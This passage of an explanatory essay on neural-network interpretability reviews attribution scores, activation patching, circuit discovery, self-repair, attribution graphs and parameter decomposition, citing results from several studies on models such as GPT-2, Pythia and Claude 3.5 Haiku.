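Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, because a worst-case theorem might matter little in practice. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the scores predicted the direction or size of the effect. SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as random guessing in almost all the tests. The plain gradient sometimes did much better on tabular data, which makes sense because the changes were fairly small, but every method was close to guessing on images.

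Their remedy is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then run the network on altered inputs. To check whether a ten-pixel watermark affects a diagnosis, one would alter those pixels many times. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect an effect of more than 1% at least 90% of the time, with no false alarms, provided the output can't change faster than the input. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this remedy has the same weakness as the exact searches for causes.

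### Rankings that hold for every model

Caraker and colleagues prove a different impossibility result, about ranking features by their overall importance to a model. They show that such a ranking cannot always be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking agrees with the model's own scores, and a stable ranking is the same for every model trained on the task. A complete ranking puts one feature above the other in every pair, which is unrelated to whether scores add up.

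No ranking can have all three properties if two features are correlated and some models rely more on the first while others rely more on the second. The two networks described earlier, one copying A and the other copying B, are an extreme case. A stable ranking that puts either feature first is unfaithful to the network that copies the other.

The theorem is about a set of equally good models. It doesn't prevent us from explaining one fixed network's output, because that ranking need not suit any other network. But it matters to a bank that retrains its model every month and tells applicants which factor counted most. Caraker and colleagues report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They recommend averaging the scores of at least 25 models and accepting ties between features that the average can't separate. The averaged scores describe what such models tend to rely on, but they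 can be wrong about any one model.

### Shares of a total

The best defence of these scores is that they were designed to divide a total. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* (Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) compares this to three friends splitting a bill of thirty dollars, where the shares must add up to thirty. If a network sets insurance premiums, a customer may reasonably ask how much of the gap between their premium and a typical one is due to their age and how much to their address. A list of but-for causes would not give those amounts. On this view, equal scores for the OR and AND neurons are correct, because the inputs are interchangeable in both and an equal split is the only fair one.

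Even then, there can be more than one reasonable way to divide the total. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that outputs the smaller of two inputs, here 1 and 3, with a baseline of 0 for both. Integrated gradients gives the first input the full score of 1, because it is the smaller one all along the line from the baseline. The Shapley value gives each input 1/2, because the output stays at 0 until both have risen. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either result seems somewhat subjective. Both inputs were but-for causes, since the output would have been 0 if either had been 0.

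### Dividing a network's performance among its neurons

Neuroscientists use Shapley values to study lesions, treating the parts of a brain or network as the players and damaged parts as absent. They do this partly because lesions can interact. In the Sprague effect, for example, a second lesion partly or completely restores behaviour that the first disrupted.

In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) first silenced each neuron and cut each connection, one at a time, in a small network that had evolved to play Space Invaders. The intact network averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random moves. Silencing neuron 0 made almost no difference, but cutting the connection from neuron 0 to itself harmed performance more than any other single lesion. Presumably, the neuron sent harmful signals without this self-connection and no signals when silenced.

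They then silenced neurons in many combinations, using 1,000 random orders, and calculated Shapley values. Neuron 0 now ranked as the most important. A value of 80 would mean that a neuron accounted for just under a quarter of the 337 points, and a negative value would mean that it made the network play worse on average.

The single lesion correctly showed that the intact network could do without neuron 0, though Fakhar and Hilgetag call the results of single lesions biased. The Shapley value measures neuron 0's average contribution across networks with many other neurons missing, and those damaged networks never played the original games. This average is useful for finding parts whose role a backup would hide, but it doesn't show that the network needed neuron 0 to reach its score.

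A Shapley value for the average score also gives little information about any one move. Fakhar and colleagues therefore calculated a separate set of Shapley values for each moment of a network's output, in a network trained to continue an irregular signal. One neuron's activity barely fluctuated, so anyone judging by a recording of activity would have underestimated its contribution to the output, which was large because of what later parts of the network did with its signal.

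Researchers can rarely choose the lesions in living brains. *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke* applies the method to stroke patients, with 150 brain areas and the rest of the brain as the players. There are more than 10⁴⁵ possible combinations of damage, and any group of patients can include only a tiny fraction of them.

### Tests against known causes

For most networks, nobody has a list of true causes to compare the scores with. Researchers often remove the highest-scoring features instead and measure how far the output falls, but it may fall only because the altered input is unlike the data the network was trained on. Some researchers therefore retrain the network on altered inputs, and one such study found that many popular methods did no better than choosing features at random. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai,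 Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) blames this result partly on features with strongly negative scores, which remain in the input and give the retrained network something to learn from. A retrained network is also a different network, so its accuracy is weak evidence about what caused the original's output.

Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues avoided the problem by using logical formulas, for which they could calculate exact responsibility. They trained networks to compute the formulas perfectly, so that they could test gradient methods alongside the adapted ReX. With ten inputs, the average divergences from the exact values were:

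| Method | Formulas with AND and OR only | Formulas that may also include NOT and XOR |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted ReX | 0.046 | 0.072 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.075 | 0.105 |
| Gradient | 0.146 | 0.122 |
| Shapley values, sampled | 0.175 | 0.269 |
| KernelSHAP, a faster estimate | 0.206 | 0.303 |

XOR is the opposite of the agreement neuron, so switching an input on can raise or lower the output. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues think this makes the Shapley estimates depend heavily on which combinations the computer samples.

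Comparing Shapley values with responsibility is a little unfair, because Shapley values aren't meant to measure responsibility. When an AND neuron is silent because both inputs are off, each input has a responsibility of 1/2, but its Shapley value is zero if the baseline also has both inputs off. The tools were run at their default settings, so a different baseline might have reduced the difference.

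In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested attribution scores inside the language model GPT-2 Small. They used a second network to break the model's internal activations into features, most of them inactive at any moment, and trained a small classifier to predict from these features whether a film review was positive. They scored 116 features by their contribution to the classifier's prediction. To measure each feature's actual effect, they boosted it and recorded how far GPT-2's output shifted between "wonderful" and "awful".

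For one version of the classifier, the scores from SHAP and two gradient methods agreed fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 (1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation). Their correlation with the size of the measured effects was only 0.20 to 0.28, and the scores did not reliably predict the direction of the effects. Agreement between methods is therefore poor evidence that they have found the causes. But the scores explained the classifier, while the boosts acted on GPT-2, so part of the mismatch may come from a difference between the two models.

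Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the change in sentiment came from. When they added a clause expressing a sentiment, a feature that had changed outscored one that had not 79.2% of the time. When they deleted the word that carried the sentiment, the figure was 52.0%, barely above chance. A likely reason is that a feature that has become inactive looks the same as those that are normally inactive, so it gets a score near zero. If so, these scores have trouble with any output caused by something missing, like the hidden frame of the deckchair.

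*FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that attribution scores can identify causes. It uses Lappalainen and colleagues' model of the fly's visual system, which has 604 adjustable connection strengths, one for each pair of connected cell types. Dhawan changed each connection separately in ten trained versions of the model and measured the effect on the model's estimate of motion. In the main test, Dhawan replaced a connection's signal with its average over other films.

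Dhawan compared the results with a score that uses gradients to estimate the effect of altering each connection. When the score estimated the effect of this same replacement, its average rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.872. When it instead estimated the effect of setting the connection to zero, the correlation fell to 0.126, although this version had a correlation of about 0.89 with the measured effects of setting connections to zero. Both versions were fairly good at picking out the most influential connections. The replacement version's top 20 included about 13 of the true top 20, and the zero version's included about 10.

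An attribution score can be a good substitute for running a specific intervention, but even a perfect score would not identify a set of connections sufficient to produce the output. Dhawan kept only the highest-ranked connections, set the rest to zero, and counted how many the model needed to reproduce its responses to at least six of eight films. The model needed a median of 320 of the 604 connections when they were ranked by their true individual effects, and all 604 when they were ranked by the gradient score.

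## What does switching off or replacing an internal part show?

Dhawan tested attribution scores by replacing signals inside a network and measuring what changed. Researchers run the same kind of experiment on language models to find out which internal parts produced an answer. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a score. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes the two main components of the transformer, the usual design for these models. Attention layers move information between tokens, and MLP layers process the information at each token. Researchers often switch off or replace single neurons in the MLP layers, or attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer.

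### One prompt, three runs

The experiment behind Mueller's example of "The manager", which should continue with "is" and not "are", is called activation patching. It takes three runs:

1. Run the model on "The managers" and save the activation of one internal part.
2. Run the model on "The manager" and record the score for "are" minus the score for "is".
3. Run the model on "The manager" again with the saved activation in place of the part's own, and record the same difference.

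The change between the second run and the third is the part's indirect effect. With invented scores, the results might look like this:

| Run | "is" | "are" | "are" minus "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The managers" | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| "The manager" | 5 | 2 | −3 |
| "The manager", one part patched | 4 | 3.5 | −0.5 |

The indirect effect is −0.5 − (−3) = 2.5, a large share of the 6 points that separate the two prompts. But "is" still has the higher score, so with this replacement the part was not a but-for cause of the answer.

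Because the two prompts differ only in number, patching finds only parts whose activations differ between singular and plural. A part that helps the model predict a verb probably has much the same activation on both prompts, so patching it has little effect. Ablation can detect such a part, because it replaces the activation with zero or with an average over other text.

Whether a part was set to zero or to an average made a large difference in Dhawan's fly model, but the choice seems to matter less for whole components of language models. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.90 to 0.97 between the accuracy losses from the two methods.

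### From single parts to a circuit

To find the circuit for a particular behaviour, researchers can start with the parts that affect the output, patch individual connections to see which earlier parts affect those, and work back towards the input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews automated versions of this search. One of them, ACDC, goes through the connections in turn and discards any whose removal hardly changes the behaviour. A faster method, EAP, estimates these effects from gradients, but may miss interactions between parts.

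Researchers then check whether the circuit is sufficient by replacing everything outside it with activations from another prompt, and whether it is necessary by removing it. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour. The circuits that people interpret can fall well short of that. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) mentions a case where their faithfulness was 0.21, where 1 would mean that the circuit fully reproduced the behaviour.

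Most circuits describe a general rule for many prompts of the same kind. A part can therefore belong to the circuit but do nothing on the prompt we want to explain, just as input D did nothing when M fired on 1110.

### When removing a part changes nothing

The first of Mueller's two problems is overdetermination. Suppose one neuron responds to geographical terms and another to political terms, and either is enough to make the model predict the name of a country. If a question contains both kinds of term, removing only one neuron changes the output very little, so a search that removes one part at a time misses both.

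Mueller expected this to be common, since engineers can remove much of a trained network without much loss of performance. But he acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated it for a group of parts acting at the same time in a large language model. When several parts contribute to the same output, their effects often add up, so removing any one of them still makes a measurable difference.

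*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) illustrates the additive case in models that answer questions about pictures, including pictures that contradict what the model learned in training. In Qwen-VL 7B, the researchers removed 21 attention heads that promote the learned answer. In 85.5% of the cases where this changed the answer, removing any one head did not, so the answer was overdetermined. Removing a single head still reduced the learned answer's lead by 0.2 to 1.7 points. In another model, PaliGemma 3B, the figure was only 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

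*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) comes closer to the full redundancy that Mueller had in mind. It describes a group of six neurons, labelled "an + vowel", in six layers of a language model. The researchers switched off the other neurons in those layers, except for some that are always on, and tested all 64 combinations of the six on 100 prompts. They measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original ones, with 0 meaning no change:

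| Neurons kept | Shift in predictions |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Only the most effective one | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

One neuron alone could produce most of its group's effect, yet removing it made almost no difference. But in another group, which copies earlier text, removing a single neuron raised the shift from 0.05 to 7.37.

The six neurons may have been redundant all along, which would be overdetermination. But because they are in different layers, a later neuron could have become more active when an earlier one was removed, which would be preemption. As with the relay circuit, we can't tell which happened from the outputs alone. We would also need to compare the neurons' activations before and after each removal.

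### Taking a part out or putting it in

Patching can go in either direction. We can take a part out of a run that produced the behaviour, or put it into a run that did not. For the OR and AND neurons, suppose that both inputs are on in the working run and both are off in the failing run:

| Neuron | Take A out of the working run | Put A into the failing run |
|---|---|---|
| OR | Still fires | Starts firing |
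| AND | Stops firing | Stays silent |

Taking A out of the working run tests whether it was necessary there. Putting A into the failing run, with everything else unchanged, tests whether it is enough. The first test finds the inputs to an AND neuron and misses those to an OR neuron, and the second does the reverse.

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) use the difference between the two tests to sort a network's connections. They class a connection as AND if only the first test finds it and as OR if only the second does. If both find it, they class it as part of an "adder", where each connection contributes separately.

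One experiment used GPT-2 small and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". Removing one OR connection had little effect. Removing one AND connection did about as much damage as removing two, while for adders, removing a second connection did considerably more damage. The OR connections into a given part came almost entirely from parts with the same function, as expected of backups.

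Circuits found with both tests were also more complete than circuits of the same size found only by taking parts out, since removing them harmed the model more. Using both tests did not make the circuits better at reproducing the behaviour by themselves, because one working route is enough for that. The sorting also depends on the threshold researchers set for each test. If one test accepts many more connections than the other, some adders end up in the wrong class.

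We can miss causes even if we use both tests. If we switch off one input in 1111, the neuron M still fires, and if we switch on one input in 0000, M stays silent. We would wrongly conclude from these results that none of the four inputs matters. We have to change several inputs together to see that they do.

### Backups and counterweights

Language models can also compensate for a missing part, which researchers call self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) that when they ablated one attention layer, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches parts off during training and might have encouraged backups. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured the effect for individual attention heads in Pythia-1B, on a million tokens of its training text. It found imperfect self-repair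 in models of various sizes and families.

The sentence about Mary and John is the best-studied case. In GPT-2 small, three attention heads called name movers copy "Mary" to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that "Mary" normally leads the competing name by 2.57 points, and that removing all three changes this lead by only 0.28. Eight known backup heads make up for the loss. Removing the name movers and backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

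A dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant part as long as the main parts are working. Gong and colleagues therefore measure each head's effect twice, once with the name movers present and once with them removed:

backup score = effect of removing the head when the name movers are missing − effect when they are present

This score ranked a backup above one of the other heads 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best attribution method that used only the intact model. When the researchers instead removed three other heads whose loss did similar damage, the score's figure fell to about 40%, so the backups respond to the loss of the original heads and not to damage in general.

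They also removed the name movers while holding the recovered backups at their original outputs, and the lead of "Mary" fell sharply. The same test identified A as a cause in the relay circuit. On eight other models, adding the heads found by this method made circuits more complete than adding random heads did.

The method needs only two measurements per head, far fewer than testing every combination. But it requires the main heads as input, so it helps little when every member of a redundant group is unknown. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) instead uses the model's weights to choose groups of heads, then removes all the heads in a group together. This found redundant heads that tests on single heads had missed.

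What happens during self-repair is still in dispute. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue that backups don't switch on at all. On their account, some parts continuously push against the main signal in proportion to its strength, and removing the signal releases that pressure. They call such parts counterweights:

contribution of a part = own contribution + γ × strength of the main signal

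For a counterweight, γ is negative. If it contributes 2 with no signal and γ is −2, it contributes 1 when the signal is at half strength and nothing at the full strength of 1, where it looks dormant. A backup that switches on only when the signal fails would still contribute nothing at half strength.

Ahmad and colleagues tested this on four models that judged whether statements were true. They varied the signal in the one or two neurons that carried more than half of the verdict, from its normal value to its value on the opposite statement. Of the 81 later parts they examined, 68 responded in proportion to the signal. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the signal. Lines fitted to the responses at three signal strengths predicted the responses at two others fairly well. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the Mary and John task were counterweights.

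This is good evidence that much self-repair happens without a switch. It doesn't rule out switches elsewhere, because Ahmad and colleagues selected parts that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, and some of those parts didn't follow the rule.

The size of an ablation's effect depends on what else we hold fixed. If a part adds 3 to a score, and removing it causes another part to raise the score by 2, the score falls by only 1. If we hold the other part at its original value, the score falls by 3. The drop of 1 is the net effect of removing the part, and the drop of 3 is the part's own contribution.

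### The boulder and the hiker

Mueller's second problem affects chains of causes. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks, and the hiker survives. Without the boulder the hiker wouldn't have ducked, and without ducking the hiker wouldn't have survived. Yet the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Three neurons can behave in the same way if A excites B, A also inhibits C, and B cancels that inhibition:

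| Change | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | On | On | On |
| B off | On | Off | Off |
| A off | Off | Off | On |

Switching off part A of a network can silence part B, and switching off B can silence part C, yet C can stay on when A is switched off. Testing each link in a chain separately therefore doesn't show that the first part affected the last.

Mueller thinks we should expect this in neural networks by default, because signals usually have many routes from one part to another. An exception is a bottleneck that all signals must pass through. His argument is a good reason not to assume that effects carry through a chain, but it doesn't show how often they fail to.

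The problem makes it hard to decide which parts belong in a circuit. If we keep only the parts that change the output, we may lose the steps that explain how an important part became active. If we keep every part that affects another, the circuit becomes too large to understand.

Mueller's case study concerns Pythia 70M, a small language model that predicts "4" after a list numbered 1, 2 and 3. Marks and colleagues had found a circuit for this in 2024. It included a feature, here a pattern of activation, that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing in the circuit led into that feature. Mueller reran their method with the feature's activation as the target instead of the model's output, and found the missing steps. Features in the first layer detect particular numbers, those in the second detect series of numbers in any order, and those in the third detect increasing series.

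Mueller also found features that respond to numbers inside citations, which may reflect the test sentences more than how the model counts. The case study shows that a search aimed at the output can miss intermediate steps. It doesn't demonstrate the boulder problem itself, because Mueller doesn't show that the number detectors made no difference to the output. Their effects may have been too small to pass the threshold.

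### Tracing one answer through a copy

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps that led to one answer on one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build it from a simplified copy of the model:

1. Train a second network to imitate the MLP layers. It uses millions of features, most of them inactive at any moment, and many respond to something people can name, such as Texas.
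2. Run the prompt through a copy of the model that uses these features instead of the MLP neurons. Fix the attention patterns, which determine where the model moves information from, at their values in the original run. Add corrections for any remaining errors, so that the copy matches the original exactly on this prompt.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributed to each later one, by multiplying its activation by the weight of the link between them.
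4. Discard the features and links with little influence on the answer, and group similar features by hand.

The contributions to a feature add up because fixing the attention patterns removes most of the interactions that would prevent this. Discarding weak parts typically leaves a tenth of the features but reduces the explained behaviour by only 20%.

Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that Anthropic released in 2024. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also has a direct path from Dallas to "Austin".

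Since the graph describes the copy, the researchers tested it by changing features in the original model:

| Change | Answer |
|---|---|
| Inhibit the features for Dallas | Other state capitals |
| Inhibit the features for naming a capital | Words that aren't capitals |
| Replace the features for Texas with those for California | Sacramento |

The last result is strong evidence that the model can use an intermediate step for the state. The first two are harder to interpret as but-for tests, because inhibiting a feature here meant setting it to a negative multiple of its normal value, which goes further than switching it off. If the features for Texas had only been switched off, the shortcut might still have produced "Austin".

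Ameisen and colleagues also found parallel routes in arithmetic. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku works out the last digit on one route and the approximate size of the sum on others. Inhibiting the features for the final 6 made the model answer 98 instead of 95. The features for the approximate size were mostly unaffected.

A feature can appear in the graph without mattering much. *ADAG* (2026) groups features automatically and applies this method to the question about Dallas in another model, Llama 3.1 8B. Altering one group made "Texas" the most likely answer, at 93.4%, but altering several others left "Austin" at 94% or more.

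### Where the copy and the original differ

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Without the corrections, the copy's output often differs from the original's. For an 18-layer research model, the best copy chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had excluded easier prompts, where the original's confidence was at least 80%. Some later copies match much better. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports agreement on 98.7% of tokens for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, though on different prompts. In *DifFRACT* (2026), a copy of an image generator kept the composition of its pictures but changed textures and small objects.

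As with the OR neuron and the relay circuit, matching outputs don't show that two networks work in the same way. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this objection to these copies. The corrections don't answer it, because they guarantee a match on the prompt whatever the copy's mechanism is.

Interventions are better evidence because they can reveal different mechanisms behind the same output. Ameisen and colleagues compared the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. When they altered the copy and the original in the same way, the results were reasonably similar one layer later but diverged considerably over further layers. A graph is therefore more reliable for neighbouring steps than for long chains.

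Fixing the attention patterns also leaves some answers unexplained. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph links this answer to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that the model looked there because "Aunt" came before it. In another case, the model refused a request for malicious code that had scrambled spelling. The graph at the scrambled words consisted almost entirely of corrections, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

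The graphs also include only active features by default, although an inactive feature can be part of the cause. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, we need to know that the "unable to answer" features were inactive. The researchers found these features by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin, for whom they were active. Without a suitable comparison, the researchers would have had to search through tens of millions of inactive features.

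## Which weights did a network use on a given input?

Ablation and attribution graphs show which activations mattered to an output. The weights that produced those activations stay the same for every input, but the network may not need all of them each time. One could try to measure how much a weight was used by multiplying it by the input that passed through it. Suppose a neuron has weights of 4 and 3 and a bias of −2, and fires if its total is above zero. When both inputs are on, the total is 4 + 3 − 2 = 5, and the weights contributed 4 and 3 to it.

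| Change | Total | Does it fire? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | Yes |
| Set the weight of 4 to zero | 1 | Yes |
| Set the weight of 3 to zero | 2 | Yes |
| Set both weights to zero | −2 | No |

The neuron would have fired without either weight, so neither was a but-for cause. The shares account for the total, but the neuron needed only a small part of it to fire.

Multiplying each weight by its input rules out any weight whose input is zero, such as D's weight when the neuron M fired on 1110. But most activations in a language model are not exactly zero, so this excludes few weights.

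### Why single weights are poor units

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, imagine a network that has learned that the sky is blue. The weights that store this fact may be spread across many neurons in several layers, and may also help with unrelated tasks. *The Ups and Downs of Backprop Weights* (2026) notes that in an ordinarily trained weight matrix, several functions can depend on overlapping combinations of weights, with no explicit division between them.

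A layer with two inputs and two outputs is enough to show the problem. Each of its four weights is the sum of two parts:

| Weight | Sum piece | Difference piece | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 to output 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Input 2 to output 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Input 1 to output 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Input 2 to output 2 | 1 | −3 | −2 |

The sum piece responds to the sum of the inputs, and the difference piece responds to the difference between them. If both inputs are 1, the outputs are 4 and 2. The difference piece adds nothing because the inputs are equal, so we could remove it without changing either output. If the inputs are 1 and −1, the outputs are 2 and 6, and only the difference piece contributes because the inputs sum to zero. All four weights contribute in both cases, even though only one piece does.

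The weights alone don't require this division. We could also split them by input, with 3 and 4 in one piece and 1 and −2 in the other. A layer whose inputs were always equal or opposite would then need both pieces every time. But if only one input were on at a time, splitting by input would be better, because each case would need only one piece.

### Dividing the weights into pieces

Parameter decomposition is a way of finding such pieces by training. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix W as a sum:

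W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + U_C V_Cᵀ

V is the pattern of incoming activations that a piece responds to, and U is the pattern it adds to the output. The better the activations match V, the more of U the piece adds. For the sum piece, V is (1, 1) and U is (2, 1). Mathematicians call a matrix of this form rank-one. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, because a network can carry out more functions than it has neurons. One extra piece holds whatever the others leave out, and training keeps it small.

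The pieces should have four properties:

1. They add up to the original weights.
2. As few as possible are causally important on any one input.
3. The causally important pieces reproduce the output together with any selection of the others.
4. Each piece does as little computation as possible.

A piece is "causally important" on an input to the extent that we can't remove it without changing the output. Testing every combination of pieces would take too long, so a second network learns to predict each piece's importance, g, on a scale from 0 to 1. The method then lets us multiply the piece by any number between g and 1, so we have to keep it at full strength if g is 1 but can weaken or remove it if g is 0.

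The third property makes the important pieces an approximate sufficient set, even though the definition sounds like the but-for test. Keeping those pieces should give nearly the same output whatever fraction of the other pieces remains. Testing for sufficiency and testing for necessity can give different results when an output is overdetermined, as it was for the neuron with weights of 4 and 3. Neither weight was necessary, but a method that looks for the fewest important pieces would list one of them.

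### From gradients to adversarial removal

Braun and colleagues' original method used gradients to estimate how much each piece affected the output on a given input. It kept a fixed number of the highest-scoring pieces and trained them to reproduce the output together. Each piece was as large as the whole network, so the method needed a lot of compute. It also worked only if the researchers chose roughly the right number of pieces to keep. And gradients often don't accurately predict the effect of removing part of a network.

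*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced the rank-one pieces and the network that predicts importance. The method multiplied the unimportant pieces by random numbers during training and required the output to stay the same, instead of relying on gradients. Both this method and the original recovered the known mechanisms of toy networks, and the stochastic version also succeeded on some toy networks where the original did poorly.

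Random removal proved too weak a test for language models. Suppose 100 pieces judged unimportant contribute to a score, and they cancel out because half add 0.1 each and half subtract 0.1 each. Multiplying each contribution by a random number between 0 and 1 typically shifts the score by only about 0.3, but removing just the pieces that subtract raises it by 5.

The 2026 method therefore adds an adversarial search for the partial removals that do the most damage. Training then adjusts the pieces and their importance scores to withstand these removals. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without this search, some removals of pieces scored as unimportant made the network's predictions worse than random guesses.

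The search also rules out a lookup table made by inventing a separate piece for every training example, each giving the right output when all the others are absent. These pieces would reproduce the training data perfectly but explain nothing about the network. Such a division fails the third requirement because leaving some of the other pieces in place would ruin the output.

### A language model in ten thousand pieces

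Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They divided its 24 main weight matrices, which contain about 28 million of those parameters, and left out the parameters that convert tokens into activations and back. Training used 9,972 of the 38,912 available pieces. On average, 205 of the 9,972 used, or 2.1%, had an importance above zero at any one token.

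The researchers tested the pieces by measuring the model's loss on new text. A lower loss means better predictions. The last column shows how much of its training the original model needed to reach the same loss.

| Pieces in use | Loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important pieces and random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
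| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

So about 200 pieces per token reproduce much of the model's behaviour, but what they leave out took most of the training to learn.

The adversarial search still finds damaging combinations if it runs for long enough. After 20 steps, the model's predictions had moved 0.83 from the original ones, where 0 means no change, and after 160 steps they had moved 25.3. Bushnaq and colleagues want to improve on this, but they don't want complete robustness, because a network that stores many functions in few neurons will always have slight interference from functions it isn't using. An unrestricted search could add up all the interference in one direction, as with the 100 pieces. They therefore make the search reuse its choices across many inputs, so that it finds systematic faults rather than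 faults that appear only in a single text.

A single piece often spans several of the units that researchers usually remove, such as attention heads. For example, two pieces that are active on nearly every token produce attention to the previous token in several heads at once, although one head in the second attention layer seems to specialise in it. Removing one of these two pieces sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most other pieces of the same matrix changed it very little.

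### Why the model wrote "her"

Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the pieces needed for this one prediction and found 150. They then used gradients to estimate how strongly each piece influenced the later ones, and described the two routes that contributed most:

- Pieces in the first MLP layer respond to "princess", among other things, and the last attention layer carries the information that she is female forward to "lost".
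- Pieces in the third MLP layer respond to "lost" as a verb and promote pronouns that could follow it.

In the original model, removing one piece at the end of the "princess" route changed the top prediction from "her" to "his". That piece was therefore a but-for cause of the "her" prediction.

When the researchers repeated the search without the adversary, they found only six pieces, which lay almost entirely on the same two routes. The six looked like a complete explanation until the adversary tested them. The table gives the probability of "her":

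| Treatment of all other pieces | 150 pieces kept | Six pieces kept |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 1.000 | 0.895 |
| Weakened at random | 0.999 | 0.969 |
| Weakened adversarially | 0.443 | Below 0.0005 |

With the other pieces removed, both groups predicted "her" more confidently than the original model did. This is a warning sign, because the removal also took away support for other words. The six pieces can produce "her" by themselves, but they can't suppress the routes that lead to other words. Similarly, a few pixels were enough for the label "ladybug" on a masked background, but not once more of the photograph was visible.

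One could object that the adversary tests networks that never existed, with some routes half disabled, so the 150 pieces may include some that mattered only in those conditions. But another of the paper's examples suggests that the adversary finds causes that simple removal misses. After "< u , v", the model predicts the closing bracket ">" with a probability of 0.547. Bushnaq and colleagues removed a group of pieces in the second attention layer and measured the probability again:

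| Setting in which they removed the group | Probability of ">" |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.015 |
| Circuit, with all other pieces removed | About 1.000 |
| Circuit, with other pieces weakened adversarially | 0.021 |

The original model needed these pieces but the circuit by itself didn't, so anyone who tested the circuit only in isolation would have missed them. In a post with the same title as the paper, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers say such results cast some doubt on the circuits found by most other methods.

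They also analysed "The prince lost", which the model continues with "his". That prediction needed 160 pieces, 95 of them shared with the princess sentence. A search without the adversary again found six pieces. With only these six, the model predicted "his" for the princess sentence too. Apparently the model predicts "his" by default and needs a signal of femaleness to predict "her".

Even a diagram of 150 pieces with arrows between them is not a full explanation. The arrows show how strongly one piece influenced another on this sentence, but not what function connects them, and nobody could calculate the model's output from the diagram.

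### Editing the weights by hand

If a piece does what researchers think it does, editing it should change the model's behaviour in a predictable way. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a piece that is active at the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but rarely on other colons. They kept V the same and replaced U with a pattern that promotes the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as ":o", a surprised face.

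The edit required no training, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects. Bushnaq and colleagues say they chose this task because the model had a few pieces devoted to emoticons, so this result doesn't show how often such edits would work.

Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) provide a stricter test in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*. They look only for the pieces of the weights that a model uses on chosen inputs and leave the rest undivided, which makes the method practical for larger models. In a 12-layer model, they studied two common lines of Python code, "import numpy as" (followed by "np") and "import pandas as" (followed by "pd"). They found 248 pieces, some used for only one line and some for both.

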